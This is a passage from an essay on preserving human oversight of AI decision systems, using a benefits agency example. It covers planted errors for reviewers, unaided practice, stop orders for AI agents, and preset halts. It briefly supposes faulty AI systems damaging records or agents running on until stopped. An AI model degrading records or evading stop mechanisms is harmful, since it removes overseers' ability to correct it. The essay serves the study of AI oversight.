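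At many European airports, officers who spot too few fake threats in X-ray images have to retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that officers at one airport caught 88% of the fakes. But 51 officers who rated a sample of the images judged about a third flawed or unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. An officer who learns to recognise bad fakes will score well without getting better at finding weapons.

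The study did not measure how many real threats officers find. American airports also use fake images, and ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got banned items through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those results show that a high score on planted threats is poor evidence that a whole checkpoint works. This doesn't mean the fake images failed, because the attempts also tested body scanners and searches by hand.

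Planting 100 wrong decisions a month would cost the benefits agency about $800 in reviewers' time. If reviewers caught 60, their true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%, an estimate precise enough to reveal a fall to 30%. The agency would learn little about any one reviewer, who would see only two planted errors a month. It also couldn't plant kinds of errors that nobody had thought of.

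Mitchell and colleagues suggest that staff who miss planted errors should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Staff would then have a reason to look for the planted errors and neglect other errors.

### Practice without AI

Aviation has the longest experience of making people practise tasks that a machine normally does. In 2009 Air France flight 447 stalled and fell into the Atlantic after faulty airspeed readings caused the autopilot to disconnect, leaving the crew to fly by hand. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, the accident report listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the causes, and airline guidelines now recommend regular manual flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration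 issued a safety alert encouraging this practice in 2013, according to *An Intelligent Evaluation Algorithm for Pilot Flight Training Ability*. Since 2019 American airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to handle stalls and unreliable airspeed readings by hand.

It is hard to tell how much this has helped. *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon* cites an analysis in which over 60% of investigated accidents involved errors in manual handling, often when control passed from automation to the pilot. This shows why practice might matter but doesn't establish that the guidelines work. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the regulator lacked a good way to know how often airline pilots flew by hand. The best support is still the study of 126 pilots in which recent practice predicted performance,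 but that study was observational.

Mitchell and colleagues want people who oversee AI to do the underlying task regularly without it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes the same for surgeons, with periodic tests. If each of the agency's 50 reviewers spent one day in ten deciding new claims unaided, they would decide 80 claims a day at a cost of $800 in wages. The AI could decide the same claims separately, which would give the agency a daily record of where the reviewers' independent decisions differ from the AI's. The agency needs this record to interpret its override rate.

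### Asking for a judgement first

Reviewers can also form their own view of ordinary cases before they see the AI's answer, since seeing it first can strongly sway their judgment. In an experiment cited by *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, radiologists read mammograms correctly about 80% of the time, but only 20% to 45% of the time when a supposed AI system gave them a wrong suggestion. The effect was smaller, but still present, among more experienced radiologists.

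In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested interfaces that don't show an AI's advice right away. Their 199 participants replaced ingredients to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to make their own choice, wait, or ask before they saw the AI's advice. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw it immediately with an explanation, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. A company that chooses its software by user satisfaction will probably remove such a feature.

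Having people record their judgement first also takes longer. An agency that can't afford to have people read every claim would have to reserve this method for a sample of claims and for the most serious refusals.

### When a human makes the result worse

Putting a person in charge of each decision can lower its quality. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, working with it improved their results by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, adding people made its results worse by 0.54.

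Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain. Later evidence doesn't suggest the problem is going away. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an October update of the same work, covers 1,955 comparisons and finds that human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, combinations fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. Results varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

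The benefits agency example shows why. Five of every 1,000 decisions are wrong, and reviewers who read all 1,000 would correct three of those. If they also wrongly changed 1% of the correct decisions, they would add about ten errors, leaving about 12 instead of five.

The experiments are a strong argument against letting a lone reviewer overrule a system that is usually right, but a much weaker one against having reviewers at all. They compared how well people and AI do a task, and didn't test whether people could notice a faulty update or take over after a shutdown. The agency could require a second reviewer to agree before anyone changes a decision, and use the reviewers' findings to repair the system.

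Better AI can also make the people who work with it careless. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes recruiters who read applications less carefully with a high-quality AI and did worse than colleagues with a deliberately imperfect one. A law that merely requires human approval would therefore lead to less careful review as AI improves, and people might approve decisions without checking them at all.

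### Keeping authority with people

Moon and Boudreaux recommend "agency evaluations", which would test whether an AI system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes the options people see. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, such as in government, the military and critical infrastructure.

A rule could require at least two people in every minimal coalition, meaning every group with just enough votes to carry a decision. A five-member committee that decides by majority would fail if two members were AI systems, because three of its ten minimal coalitions would contain only one person. With one AI member it would pass, since any three members would include at least two people. But a committee of five people would also pass even if an AI system wrote its shortlist. To test whether the shortlist leaves out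 options the committee would choose, an evaluator could add two randomly picked rejected options to every tenth shortlist and count how often one of them wins.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for each important decision. A record made before anyone acts would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether people could still undo the decision. At the benefits agency, somebody would have had to sign the decision to class almost every claim as straightforward. Objectors' names would stay confidential so that junior employees could object safely.

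The same paper proposes a register in which every AI agent has an owner, a one-line purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date, when it would stop unless someone renewed it. This suits slow drift well, because keeping an agent running would require a decision. Busy managers may renew everything without reading it, though. Too much personal blame can also make people choose whatever is easiest to defend, and Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing very sick patients. They present no trial of their proposals, and three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review.

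They also ask AI developers to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose the agency's vendor releases an update every four weeks and a proper check takes six. After a year there would be 13 updates and only eight finished checks. Neither time shows whether a system is safe, since a long review can be a bad one, but the growing backlog is a sign that people are falling behind. Developers would also state in advance which checks must be complete before the next step. A developer could make its figures look better by counting build time from a late start or narrowing the review, so an outsider should eventually measure both times.

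To make an order to stop an AI agent effective, Perez would require every company that controls part of the agent to maintain a way to stop its part. The companies would also have to agree on a joint plan before the agent went into use. In an emergency, a public authority could give orders to cloud providers and other companies whose infrastructure the agent needs. Companies can cooperate without such a law, as they did against the Conficker computer worm from 2008, but one participant recalled that nobody could force the others to do anything because they would have quit.

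Because some harm happens before any order arrives, Perez would have the law delay certain actions that are hard to undo, for instance by holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. The agency could hold each refusal for two days before it took effect. It would also need offline copies of its records, because a faulty system could damage the information caseworkers need to take over.

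### Halts set in advance

Stock exchanges have a well-tested rule for stopping a fast process without debate. In the United States, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the rest of the day. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, and found no sign that investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped.

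China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed it for the day if it fell 7%. The market hit both limits on the first day and again on the fourth, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and colleagues, uses a mathematical model to show how the prospect of a halt can make one more likely, because investors sell early for fear that they won't be able to sell later. This danger is greater when the limits are close together and not far above the size of ordinary price movements.

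A preset halt could work well for some AI faults. The agency's reviewers find an average of 1.2 errors a day in their random sample. If the system stopped for a day whenever they found six or more in a day, and errors occurred independently, chance alone would trigger a halt about once every two and a half years. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, there would be a 98% chance of a halt on the first day.

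The same rule would almost never catch a misreading like the tenancy error, because it adds too few errors to a random sample. The agency's managers may also not want the count to reach six, even though they have no investors to worry about, and they could avoid it by calling the sixth error a query.

### What a careful firm can do alone

Many of these measures don't need anyone else's permission.

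| Who has to act | Measures |
|---|---|
| One organisation | Planted errors, practice without AI, judgement before advice, shutdown drills, a second supplier, named decision owners, published build and check times |
| Several organisations, by contract or agreement | Shared test collections, joint plans for stopping an agent, an outside supervisor who can halt work, a binding pause when checks fall behind |
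| Lawmakers | Liability for harm to outsiders, minimum service without AI, human participation thresholds, emergency orders to infrastructure companies |

The benefits agency saves about $33 million a year in wages by using AI, after paying $1 a decision. Keeping 50 extra caseworkers, giving all 100 caseworkers one day of practice in every ten, holding four drills a year, planting errors and sending some claims to a second supplier would cost roughly $2.5 million a year, less than a tenth of the saving. An agency without rivals can easily afford this, but a company may not be able to if its competitors keep the whole saving.

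*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a similar problem. People who stay independent of AI have slightly fewer children in normal times, but they are the only ones who have any when AI fails. If failures strike in 1% of generations and independence reduces a person's offspring by 10%, these rules imply that a population grows fastest in the long run when about a tenth of its members stay independent. Competition therefore preserves some independence, but according to the paper, this may be too little to keep control. Although firms differ from families, market competition could likewise preserve just enough backup capacity to survive the failures that firms expect.

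Rosenbacke and colleagues try to get round this by having developers first publish who checks their systems and who can stop them, which reveals little to competitors and doesn't slow anyone down. Hospitals, banks and investors could then favour developers that provide this information. If buyers don't ask for it, the first developer to publish gains nothing. Stronger commitments, such as a pause when checks fall behind, would take effect only once enough developers had signed.

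Outside supervision is less developed. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, but Rosenbacke and colleagues object that these evaluators would have no power to stop anything. They propose a supervisor that the companies would fund jointly and none of them could dismiss. Connecticut will run a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which the state can approve up to five organisations to verify AI models, though developers can decline to take part.

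No firm or supervisor can do much about people losing influence across a whole society. To address this, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the economy and government runs on AI, limiting AI's autonomy in some areas, and taxing the income it produces to support people's participation. They also want faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that argue for the interests of the people they represent. A single country could start the tracking immediately, but it would find a heavy tax on AI much harder to keep if investors could move their data centres to a neighbour without one.
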